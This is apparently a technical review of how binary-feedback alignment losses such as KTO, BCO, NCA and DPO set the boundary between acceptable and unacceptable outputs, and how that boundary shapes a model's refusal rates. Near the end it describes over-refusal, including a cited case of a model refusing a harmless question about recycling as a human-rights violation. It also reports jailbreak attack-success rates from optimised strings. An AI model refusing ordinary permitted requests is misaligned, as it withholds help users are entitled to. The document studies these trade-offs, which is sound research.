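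*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* gets an absolute scale in a different way, by adding two yes-or-no labels per answer to the comparisons. The labels record whether the answer exceeds a lower and a higher quality threshold. They are enough to fix both the level and the spread of the scores, but someone still has to decide what the thresholds mean.

### Turning ratings and pairs into thumbs

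Methods that learn from single labels need data already divided into acceptable and unacceptable responses. Users make this division themselves when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Researchers usually lack such data, so they convert ratings or comparisons into labels.

*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which an AI model rated several answers to each prompt. In its tests on single labels, it counts a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. To train with their method, KTO, on comparisons, Ethayarajh and colleagues labeled every chosen answer desirable and every rejected one undesirable. They call this "a naive assumption" made for simplicity and expect a subtler conversion to work better. They suggest using a threshold for ratings but don't specify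 its value.

Both rules can mislabel a correct refusal. Suppose someone asks for instructions to make nerve gas, and the model writes two replies. One says only that it can't help, while the other also explains why and gives a crisis line number. A rater scores them 2 and 4 for helpfulness. Under the rule that requires a 5, both get a thumbs-down, although refusing was right. Under the rule for pairs, the fuller refusal gets a thumbs-up and the shorter one a thumbs-down. The rule for pairs would also give a thumbs-up to the better-written reply if both had contained instructions.

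Razin's data shows how common the second mistake could be. Splitting 100 of those pairs in the same way would give a thumbs-down to at least 70 correct refusals, because at least that many pairs contain two refusals and one of the two must be rejected. At most 100 refusals would get a thumbs-up. These labels would train a model to prefer one style of refusal, but would give it only a weak signal that refusing was right.

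Another approach is to discard doubtful cases. In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) used three copies of a language model to score answers from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factual accuracy and one for conciseness. An answer counted as desirable if all three scores were at least 7 and undesirable if all were at most 4, provided that the scores were also close together. They discarded the rest, which left 3.45% of the candidates. The curt refusal might score 3 for helpfulness and 9 for the other two. It would get no label, which is better than a wrong one but teaches the model nothing about refusing.

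### What happens when the cut-off moves

Yao and colleagues also varied how strict their filter was, training with KTO each time. They measured quality on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation scored out of 10. With no filter and 54,236 examples, the model scored 7.05. Requiring all three evaluators to agree left 2,043 examples and raised the score to 7.24. They then added a critic that looked for flaws and lowered an answer's scores by at most 0.15. This removed another 172 examples, and the score rose to 7.50.

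Surprisingly, the small penalty helped more than all the earlier filtering. If the evaluators gave whole numbers, the penalty was larger than it looks, because flagged answers effectively needed a lowest score of 8 instead of 7. Stricter cut-offs stopped helping once they let through only about 1% of candidates. A stricter rubric for factual accuracy replaced about 18% of the selected examples but left the MT-Bench score almost unchanged, at 7.48.

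A stricter cut-off not only moves the line but also changes how many labels there are and how clear-cut they are, so these results don't isolate the line's effect. A related case from reinforcement learning shows why the number matters. In *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025), a model had to work out a user's preferences and earned a reward only if its estimate was similar enough to the truth. Raising the required similarity from 0.85 to 0.95 cut its score from 55.33 to 4.33. The paper attributes the drop to rewards becoming too rare to learn from, although part of it may come from scoring the model by a harder standard.

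Neither experiment measured refusals. Raising the cut-off for a thumbs-up could encourage or discourage refusing, depending on which outputs lie near the cut-off. If correct refusals tend to get middling ratings, a higher cut-off would give more of them a thumbs-down and so discourage refusing. If the middling outputs are mostly half-compliant answers to harmful requests, it would encourage refusing.

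### Strict raters and undiscerning ones

Even a fixed cut-off on a rating scale means different things to different people. *Defining and Detecting Toxicity on Social Media* (2021) treats labelling toxic posts as a signal detection problem, in which each annotator has a decision criterion that depends partly on culture. Two annotators with the same sensitivity (d') could therefore label many posts differently.

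*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports figures consistent with this from annotators who rated aesthetic quality from 1 to 5. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of scores at either extreme ranged from 10% to 81%. Yet they ranked the items fairly similarly, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.87 between each annotator's ranking and the group's. A developer who counted 4 and 5 as a thumbs-up would probably get very different labels from annotators who largely agreed about which items were better.

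Agreement was somewhat higher when the annotators compared items in pairs, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.92. If a rater takes a point off every item, the deduction cancels when two items are compared, as the per-prompt constant does in the Bradley–Terry model. Comparisons therefore remove both the rater's strictness and the information about acceptability that single labels keep.

Pooling labels from strict and lenient raters also makes the raters look less discerning than they are. Suppose two raters each have a d' of 2 for telling acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones. The lenient one gives a thumbs-up to 84% of the acceptable outputs and 16% of the unacceptable ones, and the strict one to 50% and 2.3%. If each labels half of the data, the combined rates are 67% and 9%, which give a d' of about 1.8.

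Raters also disagree because they use different evidence, not only because some are stricter. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) describes annotators who judge toxicity by trigger words, so they mark down harmless profanity and miss abuse in polite language. A rater can also be harsher about one dialect, and so have no single level of strictness. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), more conservative annotators rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist.

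Subtracting each rater's average score would correct for uniform harshness, provided the raters all scored outputs of similar quality. It wouldn't correct for a rater who looks for swear words, because that rater's scores would still mark some bad outputs as acceptable and some good ones as unacceptable.

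## Where each binary-label loss puts its boundary

The same thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels can lead to different boundaries, because each loss sets its boundary by its own rule. Cross-entropy puts it at an implicit reward of zero. Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), from Jung and colleagues, puts it midway between the average rewards of the two classes. KTO puts it at an estimate of how far the policy has moved from the reference model.

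In what follows, r is the implicit reward, β · log[π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

### A boundary at zero

Binary cross-entropy is ordinary logistic regression with r as the score:

L = −mean₊ log σ(r) − mean₋ log σ(−r)

Here mean₊ is the average over thumbs-up examples and mean₋ is the average over thumbs-down examples. An output with r = 0 gets a 50% predicted chance of a thumbs-up, so the boundary lies where the policy and the reference model give the output the same probability. At the start of training, every output, good or bad, is on this boundary.

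A thumbs-up example pushes its reward up with strength 1 − σ(r), and a thumbs-down example pushes its reward down with strength σ(r). At the boundary, where r = 0, both strengths are 0.5. If the rewards of both classes fall to −2, thumbs-up examples push up with strength 0.88 and thumbs-down examples push down with strength 0.12. A boundary fixed at zero therefore counteracts the joint fall in probabilities that DPO allows.

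Why should zero be the halfway point, though? Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, derive it from a guessing game. Someone tosses a coin and draws an output either from the best policy π* or from the reference model. Given the output, the probability that it came from the best policy is:

π*(y|x) / [π*(y|x) + π_ref(y|x)] = σ( log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] )

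This is 50% exactly when both models are equally likely to produce the output. Their method, NCA, trains the policy to make this guess. (The sigmoid of r equals this probability only if β = 1, but the boundary is at zero for any β.)

NCA works with K rated outputs per prompt. A constant α controls how much the ratings matter, and each output gets a weight w_i, equal to exp(rating_i/α) divided by the sum of that quantity over all K outputs. The loss is:

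L = −Σ_i [ w_i · log σ(r_i) + (1/K) · log σ(−r_i) ]

The first term raises an output's reward, and the second lowers it. They balance at r_i = log(K · w_i), so an output's reward is above zero if its weight is more than the average, 1/K.

Suppose that α is 1 and two answers have ratings of 2 and 4. Their weights are 0.12 and 0.88, and their target rewards are −1.43 and 0.57. Ratings of 7 and 9 would give the same targets. NCA's zero is therefore a kind of average of what the reference model writes for that prompt, leaning towards the best answers, rather than a fixed standard of quality. Chen and colleagues show that the best answer to a prompt always has an ideal reward of at least zero. They present this as an advantage because it stops good answers from becoming less likely. It also means that if the reference model gives only harmful answers to a harmful prompt, the least harmful of them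 is on the acceptable side.

With an ordinary preference pair, α goes to zero, so the preferred output gets all the weight and its target is log 2, or about 0.69. The rejected output has no lower limit. In Chen's experiments, this kept the preferred output's probability from falling, whereas it fell under DPO.

### BCO: halfway between the two classes

BCO starts from cross-entropy and subtracts a shift δ from every reward:

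L = −mean₊ log σ(r − δ) − mean₋ log σ(δ − r)

(The full loss also weights each thumbs-down example by how typical its prompt is of the thumbs-up data.)

The reason for the shift comes from a comparison with DPO. Take a preferred output with reward r_w and a rejected one with reward r_l, and write a = r_w − δ and b = δ − r_l. The cross-entropy for the two outputs is:

−log σ(a) − log σ(b) = log[(1 + e^(−a))(1 + e^(−b))]

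= log[1 + e^(−(a+b)) + e^(−a) + e^(−b)]

The shift cancels in the sum a + b, which is r_w − r_l. DPO's loss for the same pair is therefore:

−log σ(a + b) = log[1 + e^(−(a+b))]

The two expressions differ only by the term e^(−a) + e^(−b) inside the logarithm. That term is positive, so cross-entropy is larger than DPO's loss whatever the shift. Reducing cross-entropy to a given value therefore guarantees that DPO's loss is below that value. Jung and colleagues' printed proof has the extra term outside the logarithm, but this error doesn't affect the conclusion.

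The best shift makes the extra term as small as possible. The product of e^(−a) and e^(−b) is e^(−(a+b)), which doesn't depend on δ. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so a = b, and:

δ = (r_w + r_l) / 2

For example, suppose the preferred output has a reward of −2 and the rejected one has −4. DPO's loss is only 0.13 because the preferred output's reward is higher by 2. Without a shift, cross-entropy is 2.15, nearly all of it from the preferred output, whose reward is below zero. With a shift of δ = −3, cross-entropy drops to 0.63.

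The shift therefore brings cross-entropy closer to DPO, including one of DPO's weaknesses. If every reward falls by 2, the midpoint also falls by 2, and the loss is unchanged once δ has adjusted. With a boundary fixed at zero, the same fall would have strengthened the upward push on thumbs-up examples.

Single labels don't come in pairs, so BCO uses class averages instead:

δ = ½ (mean₊ r + mean₋ r)

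In practice, Jung and colleagues use a moving average of this quantity to keep training stable. This average no longer exactly minimises the mean of the extra term unless the reward distributions have a suitable shape, such as two normal distributions of equal width.

In signal detection terms, the midpoint between two such curves is the neutral criterion, c = 0, which is best only when the base rates and the severity of each kind of error balance out. The derivation of δ uses neither. Jung and colleagues chose the midpoint because it tightens a bound on another loss, not because it minimizes the harm from misclassifying outputs as acceptable or unacceptable.

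Suppose thumbs-up outputs have an average reward of 1 and thumbs-down outputs −1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and there are nine thumbs-down outputs for every thumbs-up. If both errors matter equally, the best cut-off is 1.10, as in the earlier example with requests. BCO's formula averages each class separately, so δ stays at 0. At that cut-off, 16% of the thumbs-down outputs are above δ.

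An implementation that pooled all the rewards would do worse. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, describe standard BCO as averaging the two classes jointly, and warn that this makes δ drift towards the larger class when a batch is unbalanced. In the example, the pooled average is −0.8, and 42% of the thumbs-down outputs are above it. The large number of thumbs-down outputs has moved the boundary down, when it was a reason to move it up. Ma and colleagues keep a separate moving average for each class and take the midpoint of the two, which removes the drift but still leaves the boundary at a neutral midpoint. They tested this method on imitating individual users' writing, where refusals don't arise.

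### KTO: a boundary that follows the policy

Ethayarajh and colleagues took KTO's form from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. For KTO, the reference point is everything else the model might have written. With λ_D and λ_U as the label weights, the losses for a single example are:

thumbs-up: λ_D · [1 − σ(r − βz₀)]

thumbs-down: λ_U · [1 − σ(βz₀ − r)]

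The reference point z₀ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy from the reference model. Calculating it exactly would mean drawing outputs from the policy and averaging log[π_θ / π_ref] over them. The boundary is at βz₀ in units of implicit reward. The boundary starts at zero and can't be negative, because the divergence can't be negative.

If the policy has become four times as likely to give a certain reply, the log ratio is 1.39. The reply is above the boundary under cross-entropy but below it under KTO with z₀ = 3, because KTO requires a reply's log ratio to exceed the average for the policy's own outputs.

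If the policy always gave the same reply to a prompt, that reply's log ratio would equal the average, so the reply would sit exactly on the boundary. An exact z₀ would thus keep a policy from moving all its usual replies far above the boundary. Ethayarajh and colleagues make the similar point that if the policy raises the reward of a desirable output bluntly, the divergence rises too, and the loss doesn't improve.

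For stability, KTO treats z₀ as a constant when computing the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model. A thumbs-up therefore always raises its output's probability and a thumbs-down always lowers it, and the boundary's position affects only the size of the change.

Drawing fresh outputs from the policy at every step would be slow, so KTO estimates z₀ from the examples already in the batch. It pairs each prompt with the output that belongs to the next prompt, and the last prompt with the first output. For a batch of m examples:

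ẑ₀ = max( 0, (1/m) · Σ_i log[π_θ(y_j|x_i) / π_ref(y_j|x_i)] ), where j = (i mod m) + 1

A batch might pair a question about soup with a reply about a frozen laptop. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid pairing each question with its own reply because people often chose those replies as especially good or bad examples, so the rewards tend to be extreme.

The estimate is biased in several ways:

- The outputs don't come from the policy, so their average log ratio isn't the divergence.
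- The policy may learn to make undesirable outputs less likely after any prompt, which pulls the estimate down.
- The clamp at zero pulls it up. If two batches give raw averages of −2 and 2, the clamped values are 0 and 2, and their mean is 1 instead of 0.
- All prompts in the batch share one value, although the policy may have changed a great deal on some and hardly at all on others.

A refusal such as "I can't help with that" fits almost any prompt. If training makes refusals more likely everywhere, the mismatched pairs that contain one should raise ẑ₀. The rise should be smaller if refusals become more likely only after harmful prompts. The boundary therefore depends partly on how many refusals are in the batch and how indiscriminately the model now refuses.

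If supervised fine-tuning on the same desirable outputs comes first, KTO's estimate ẑ₀ soon approaches zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that developers can then skip the estimation to save computation and set ẑ₀ to zero. With that setting, KTO has the same boundary as plain cross-entropy, but the two losses still behave differently on either side of it.

### How hard each example pushes

The table shows how strongly a thumbs-up example pushes its reward up at different distances from the boundary, with λ_D set to 1 and the boundary held fixed for the step.

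| Reward minus boundary | Cross-entropy or BCO | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Cross-entropy gives the most weight to the examples the model gets most wrong, whereas KTO gives the most weight to those near the boundary and almost none to the rest, including the ones that are badly wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues think this can help or hurt. A thumbs-up example with a very low reward may have the wrong label, in which case ignoring it is sensible. But the label may also be correct and hard to learn, in which case the model may fail to learn it.

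Correct refusals could end up far below the boundary. Suppose a dataset contains many thumbs-down refusals of harmless requests and a few thumbs-up refusals of harmful ones. Early in training, the larger group may lower the reward of all refusals, because they are worded alike. If the thumbs-up refusals end up 4 below the boundary, cross-entropy still pushes their reward up at almost full strength, but KTO barely pushes it up. A model trained with KTO could therefore keep answering those harmful requests even though the labels were right.

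For the same reason, the boundary's location matters more for KTO than for cross-entropy. With KTO, raising the boundary by 2 reduces the push on a thumbs-up example at the old boundary from 0.25 to 0.10. With cross-entropy, the same change increases the push from 0.50 to 0.88.

### Graded and all-or-nothing solutions

The two shapes also lead to different end points. Suppose many people rate the same output and a share p give it a thumbs-up. Let s = σ(reward − boundary), with the boundary fixed, and assume the model can give each output any reward independently of the others.

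With cross-entropy, the average loss for this output is −p · log(s) − (1 − p) · log(1 − s). It is lowest at s = p, so:

reward − boundary = log[p / (1 − p)]

This is the log-odds of a thumbs-up. It is 1.39 for an output that 80% of raters approve, 0.04 for one that 51% approve and −0.04 for one that 49% approve.

KTO's average loss is:

λ_D · p · (1 − s) + λ_U · (1 − p) · s = λ_D · p + s · [λ_U · (1 − p) − λ_D · p]

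This loss is linear in s, so it is lowest at one end of the range. If λ_D · p is greater than λ_U · (1 − p), the loss keeps falling as s approaches 1, and the reward grows without limit. If it is smaller, the reward falls without limit. With equal weights, the reward grows without limit whether 51% or 99% of raters approve an output, and falls without limit if 49% approve.

Whether KTO ultimately favors an output therefore depends on which class is denser at that output after weighting, not on the reference point z₀. The label weights set how heavily each type of error counts, so doubling λ_U raises the share of raters who must approve an output from half to two thirds. The reference point affects only how fast training reaches the outcome and whether it stalls before then.

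Real training doesn't reach either solution exactly. The probabilities for a prompt must add up to one, so rewards can't all rise together, and developers stop training long before any reward is infinite. Even with cross-entropy, where the ideal rewards are graded, a small β can make the model's behaviour nearly all-or-nothing. Suppose raters approve 55% of refusals and 45% of answers to some borderline request. The ideal rewards differ by only 0.40, but with β = 0.1 the log ratios differ by 4.0, so training multiplies the odds of refusing rather than answering by about 55.

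Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, describe the same contrast in terms of the distance between the distributions of aligned and unaligned outputs. At its minimum, a loss of this kind measures that distance. They match KTO with total variation distance and BCO with Jensen–Shannon divergence.

With equal weights and equally large classes, the lowest possible loss is 1 − TV for KTO and ln(4) − 2 · JS for BCO, where TV is the total variation between the two distributions and JS is their Jensen–Shannon divergence. Total variation is one minus the overlap of the distributions. It depends only on which distribution is higher at each output and by how much, which is enough information for an all-or-nothing classifier. Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average amount of information that an output gives about which distribution it came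 from, so it also depends on how strong that evidence is.

### Moving the boundary in experiments

The direct tests of z₀ and δ date from 2024 and used small models. Ethayarajh and colleagues used KTO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, with and without z₀. Removing z₀ lowered the score from 53.5 to 49.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 52.6 to 49.0 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. General knowledge and programming scores changed by no more than 0.2 points.

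The shape of the loss mattered more than the boundary. Keeping z₀ but replacing σ with log σ, which turns KTO into a form of cross-entropy, lowered scores by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BIG-Bench Hard.

Jung and colleagues tested the shift δ on models of 1.6 and 7 billion parameters. On paired data, adding it to cross-entropy improved the win rate for both models on both datasets. On single labels, GPT-4 judged the smaller model's answers better than those of GPT-3.5 Turbo 12.18% of the time without the shift and 13.75% with it. The gain from the shift was small, and adding the prompt weights raised the win rate to 16.16%.

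Neither set of tests measured refusal errors. A mathematics score can't show whether a model refuses more readily, and a win rate doesn't separate refusals from everything else that makes an answer better or worse.

A later paper, *f-GRPO and Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to a test on refusals, although its stated purpose was different. It built a family of losses from different divergences and compared them with KTO, BCO and DPO. It used compliance–refusal data, in which the preferred reply refuses harmful prompts and complies with harmless ones, and the rejected reply does the opposite. This avoids the pairs of two refusals that caused the damage in Razin's experiment. The 2025 paper had found that such data separated harmful from harmless prompts more clearly inside the model than ordinary preference data did, and made the model safer.

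The 2026 paper's loss for Jensen–Shannon divergence is plain cross-entropy minus a constant. Its loss for total variation is KTO's loss with z₀ = 0 and equal weights, apart from a constant and a factor of ½. The comparison therefore includes both loss shapes, each with and without a moving boundary. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B. Attack success is the share of harmful prompts that received a harmful answer. It is listed first for prompts with an added string that an automated search optimised to defeat refusals, then for prompts from the SALAD test set.

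| Loss | Boundary | Attack success, optimised strings | Attack success, SALAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0 | 16.7% | 54.0% |
| BCO | δ | 14.3% | 45.0% |
| KTO's loss without z₀ | 0 | 11.6% | 39.0% |
| KTO | βz₀ | 21.3% | 68.4% |
| DPO | none for single outputs | 37.2% | 78.9% |

The shift seems to help slightly, and z₀ seems to do considerable harm. z₀ also lowered an average robustness score from 57.4 to 37.3 in a model of 1.5 billion parameters. The shift did not help that model, which scored 61.2 with cross-entropy and 55.9 with BCO.

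The harm may occur because a rising z₀ leaves thumbs-down outputs further below the boundary, where KTO's gradient is small. Training would then stop suppressing harmful answers too early. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that losses saturate faster than gains because z₀ can't be negative. But the comparison in the 2026 paper wasn't designed to isolate z₀, so other differences between the implementations could have contributed.

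The ideal solutions predict these results poorly. Without a moving boundary, the all-or-nothing loss did better than the graded one on the larger model and slightly worse on the smaller one. Another loss in the family, based on the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, has the same ideal rewards as cross-entropy, but its attack success on SALAD was 8.8%, compared with 54.0% for cross-entropy. Unlike cross-entropy, it pushes down the reward of a thumbs-down example with the same strength however low that reward already is. How a loss behaves away from its boundary may therefore matter more for refusals than where the boundary is.

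Haldar and colleagues also measured how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie in the model's internal representations, using the Bhattacharyya distance. It rose from 2.48 before training to 5.99 with KTO and 8.53 with BCO. For two normal distributions of equal width, this distance is d'²/8, so 5.99 would correspond to a d' of about 7, enough to tell the two kinds of prompt apart almost perfectly. Yet the KTO model gave harmful answers to 68% of the SALAD prompts. Either those prompts are much harder to separate than the ones used for the measurement, or the difference only partly determines whether the model refuses.

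The paper reports no over-refusal rate, so KTO's loss without z₀ may have produced a model that recognises harmful requests better, or one that refuses more requests of every kind. That model scored 4 points lower than the KTO model on an instruction-following test, but it could have lost those points without refusing anything. The paper's one example of over-refusal comes from a smaller model trained by reinforcement learning on a learned reward. When asked how recycling could reduce a person's carbon footprint, it replied that it couldn't support anything that violates human rights.

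## From the loss boundary to the choice between answering and refusing

A training loss compares each output's implicit reward with a boundary. The finished model picks one token at a time according to the tokens' probabilities, and the user gets a refusal if the chosen tokens form one. It doesn't compute an implicit reward or compare it with the boundary, so its developers can delete the reference model.

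Because the implicit reward measures only change from the reference model, an output can be well above the loss boundary and still be rare. If training raises the refusal rate on a request from 1% to 5%, refusing falls on the acceptable side of a boundary at zero and answering on the unacceptable side, but the model still answers 95% of the time. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that which output the policy gives a higher probability matters more, because developers sample from the policy, not from its ratio to the reference model.

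The implicit reward also sums log-probability changes over every token, but the opening words often determine whether a response is a refusal. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, measured these changes for individual tokens after DPO training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most log probabilities had changed by less than 2.5, but the largest drop in a response was typically about 10. If a drop that large occurs in the middle of a refusal, the refusal's implicit reward falls sharply, even though the model may still begin with "I can't help with that" and then continue in different words.

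### The odds of refusing after DPO

Suppose someone asks how to get into a locked phone. The person may be its owner or a thief. Let p be the probability that refusing is right, given everything the prompt reveals, and assume that a share p of raters prefer a refusal to an answer. At DPO's optimum, the odds of refusing are:

π*(refuse) / π*(answer) = [π_ref(refuse) / π_ref(answer)] · [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

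Chen, Malladi and colleagues prove this for two particular outputs, and Ethayarajh and colleagues derive the same formula. The formula also holds for all refusals and all answers as groups if the reward depends only on whether a response refuses.

The table shows how often the optimal policy refuses if the reference model answers 99% of the time and refuses the other 1%.

| p (refusing is right) | Refusals, β = 0.1 | Refusals, β = 0.5 |
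|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1% |
| 60% | 37% | 2% |
| 70% | 98% | 5% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 14% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 45% |
| 95% | over 99.9% | 78% |

Refusing becomes more likely than answering when p/(1 − p) exceeds 99^β, so the crossover is at p ≈ 0.61 for β = 0.1 and p ≈ 0.91 for β = 0.5. Under signal detection theory, these thresholds would be right if a false refusal were 1.6 times or 10 times as bad as a harmful answer, respectively. These ratios result from the reference model's existing behavior and from a drift penalty that developers usually tune for other reasons, and nobody chose them.

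β can have a large effect on the refusal criterion. For example, suppose a model has a d' of 2, harmful and harmless requests are equally common, and the reference model answers any request with 99% probability. If the trained model always gives the likelier response, its criterion c is β · ln(99)/d'. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 moves c from 0.23 to 1.15, which lowers the hit rate from 78% to 44% and the false alarm rate from 11% to 1.6%. Sampling responses also makes the threshold less sharp. At β = 0.5, it has about the same effect as adding noise to the evidence, and would lower the measured d' from 2 to about 1.8.

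Real training usually stops short of the optimum. For the policy to prefer refusing in the phone example, the DPO loss on that pair must fall from 0.69 to 0.49 with β = 0.1, or to 0.10 with β = 0.5. Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on human comparisons. When held-out loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The rankings improved substantially only much later, when the model was already overfitting. If training stops when the gap between the two implicit rewards is half its ideal size, the crossover for β = 0.1 rises from 0.61 to 0.71. Incomplete training therefore leaves the model closer to the reference model's behavior, which here means fewer refusals.

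### Contradictory labels under KTO

Ethayarajh and colleagues use the same formula to argue for KTO. Suppose 60% of raters prefer refusing and 40% prefer answering. With β = 0.1, the optimal DPO policy refuses only 37% of the time, so it usually answers, as the minority prefers. By their Theorem 4.3, a KTO update makes the majority's choice relatively more likely if the two label weights are equal.

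The comparison is uneven because it matches DPO's final policy with a single step of KTO. DPO's first step also makes refusing more likely. The proof assumes only two possible outputs and a reference point that stays fixed during the update.

With only two outputs, KTO keeps making refusal more likely after the first step whenever p is above ½, whatever the value of z₀. Given enough training, the reference model's 99% preference for answering therefore no longer matters.

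Following the majority is the right policy only if the two errors are equally bad. If a harmful answer is nine times as bad as a false refusal, the model should refuse whenever p is above 10%. A model trained using KTO with equal weights would then answer many requests that it should refuse.

### Why label weights seem to cancel

Cross-entropy on single labels has a movable boundary δ and the two label weights, so it seems to offer direct control over refusals. The following derivation is new, not a published result, and it assumes that:

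- raters label refusals and answers to the prompt equally often;
- a refusal gets a thumbs-up with probability p, and an answer with probability 1 − p;
- δ stays fixed, and training reaches the minimum of the loss;
- the model can give each output any score, independently of the others.

For a refusal, the average loss is −p · λ_D · log σ(r − δ) − (1 − p) · λ_U · log σ(δ − r). The loss for an answer has p and 1 − p swapped. Setting each derivative to zero gives the ideal rewards:

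r(refuse) = δ + ln(λ_D/λ_U) + ln[p/(1 − p)]

r(answer) = δ + ln(λ_D/λ_U) − ln[p/(1 − p)]

The difference between the two rewards is 2 · ln[p/(1 − p)], because the boundary and the weights cancel. A stricter or more lenient boundary would therefore leave the odds of refusing unchanged. For example, doubling λ_U lowers both rewards by the same 0.69.

The gap is twice as large as under DPO because each response gets its own label. With the same reference model, refusing becomes more likely than answering at p ≈ 0.56 for β = 0.1 and at p ≈ 0.76 for β = 0.5.

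### Why the scores aren't free

The last assumption can't hold if the model has only two possible responses, because their probabilities must add up to one. Suppose p is ½, δ is 0, β is 0.1 and λ_U is twice λ_D. The formulas then give both responses a reward of −0.69, which would mean cutting both probabilities to about a thousandth of their original values. That's impossible, so one response has to gain probability.

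A first-order check shows which one. Let q be the reference model's probability of refusing. At the start of training, the loss pushes the log-odds of refusing upwards with strength:

(β/4) · [λ_D · (p − q) + λ_U · (p + q − 1)]

At p = ½ this is (β/4) · (λ_D − λ_U) · (½ − q). Increasing λ_U, the weight on thumbs-down labels, therefore pushes the policy towards answering if the reference model mostly answers (q < ½) and towards refusing if it mostly refuses (q > ½).

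This happens because a rare response can lose much of its probability while barely changing that of the common one. Halving refusals from 1% to 0.5% lowers their log probability by 0.69, while the log probability of answering rises by only 0.005. When lowering either log probability would reduce the loss, the easiest way to reduce it is therefore to make the rare response rarer.

If the reference model refuses 1% of the time, training in this example reaches a minimum with a refusal rate of about 0.001%. If the reference model refuses 99% of the time, the rate at the minimum is about 99.999%. Doubling λ_D instead would raise the 1% rate to about 32%. Lowering δ by 0.69 has almost the same effect as doubling λ_U, and raising it by 0.69 has almost the same effect as doubling λ_D. For a given change in weights, KTO's first update goes in the same direction as cross-entropy's.

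Related work on other losses supports the mechanism. Ren (2025), in the thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls it the squeezing effect, in which pushing down one output moves most of its probability to the output that was already most likely. The effect is stronger when the output being pushed down was already improbable. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces it in logistic regression, without a language model, and *SPS* (2026) describes it in reinforcement learning.

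In Ren's analysis, raising the probability of one output and lowering that of another for the same prompt cancels the effect within a single step. The effect returns over longer outputs because the two texts diverge after their first few words, so the updates no longer apply to the same context. Ren fine-tuned a model for ten epochs and then switched to DPO. The probabilities of the preferred responses and of unrelated text fell, while a sequence built from the model's top choice at each position became more likely.

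### Labels on the model's own outputs

The calculation above gives refusals and answers equal numbers of labels, although the reference model hardly ever refuses. That is realistic if the refusals come from human writers or another model. If developers sample the outputs from the policy itself, refusals get only a share q of the labels, and the push becomes:

(β/2) · q(1 − q) · (λ_D + λ_U) · (2p − 1)

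Now the first update favours refusing exactly when p is above ½, and the weights change only the size of the step. But with q = 0.01 and equal weights, that step is about 25 times smaller than before, because the policy produces so few refusals to learn from.

This fits Ren's explanation of why DPO often works better on a model's own outputs. Ren also tested a less demanding remedy for outputs from other sources: fine-tuning the model on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model's responses beat the baseline's in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. The remedy is awkward for refusal training because many of the rejected responses would be harmful answers. Ren acknowledges this risk and suggests fine-tuning on a varied set of acceptable alternatives instead.

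### When only answers have labels

Feedback from users can be unbalanced in another way. If a model answers 99% of requests like the one about the phone, its users rate answers and almost never see a refusal. Suppose all the labels are on answers. The ideal reward for answering is the same as before:

r(answer) = δ + ln(λ_D/λ_U) − ln[p/(1 − p)]

Refusing has no reward that would cancel the first two terms, so a heavier λ_U now makes answering less likely. If refusing is the only alternative, refusals increase. Raising δ makes the model answer more and refuse less, even though a higher boundary looks stricter. The loss matches an output's distance from the boundary to its approval rate, so raising the boundary also raises the reward for answering.

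The table gives the value of p above which the first cross-entropy update makes refusing more likely, with δ = 0 and a reference model that answers 99% of the time.

| Label weights | Equal labels on both | Only answers labelled | Only refusals labelled | Outputs sampled from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ_D doubled | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| λ_U doubled | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

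Doubling the weight on thumbs-down labels can make the model more likely or less likely to refuse, depending on which responses have those labels. The first column is close to the third because refusals are rare under the reference model, which gives labels on them much more influence on the odds.

The second column matches the cost rule from signal detection theory. If a harmful answer is twice as bad as a false refusal, the model should refuse when p is above ⅓, and doubling λ_U gives that threshold. KTO has the same threshold in this case, λ_D/(λ_D + λ_U), which again does not depend on z₀.

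Two published methods would weaken or remove this control. Jung and colleagues introduced BCO's prompt weights to make the thumbs-down data resemble the thumbs-up data. These weights give both labels the same total weight on each prompt. If the weights were exact, the ideal reward for answering would be δ whatever the value of p, and the labels would no longer show how risky it is to answer that prompt. In practice, a small classifier estimates the weights from the prompt's text, so some of that information may remain.

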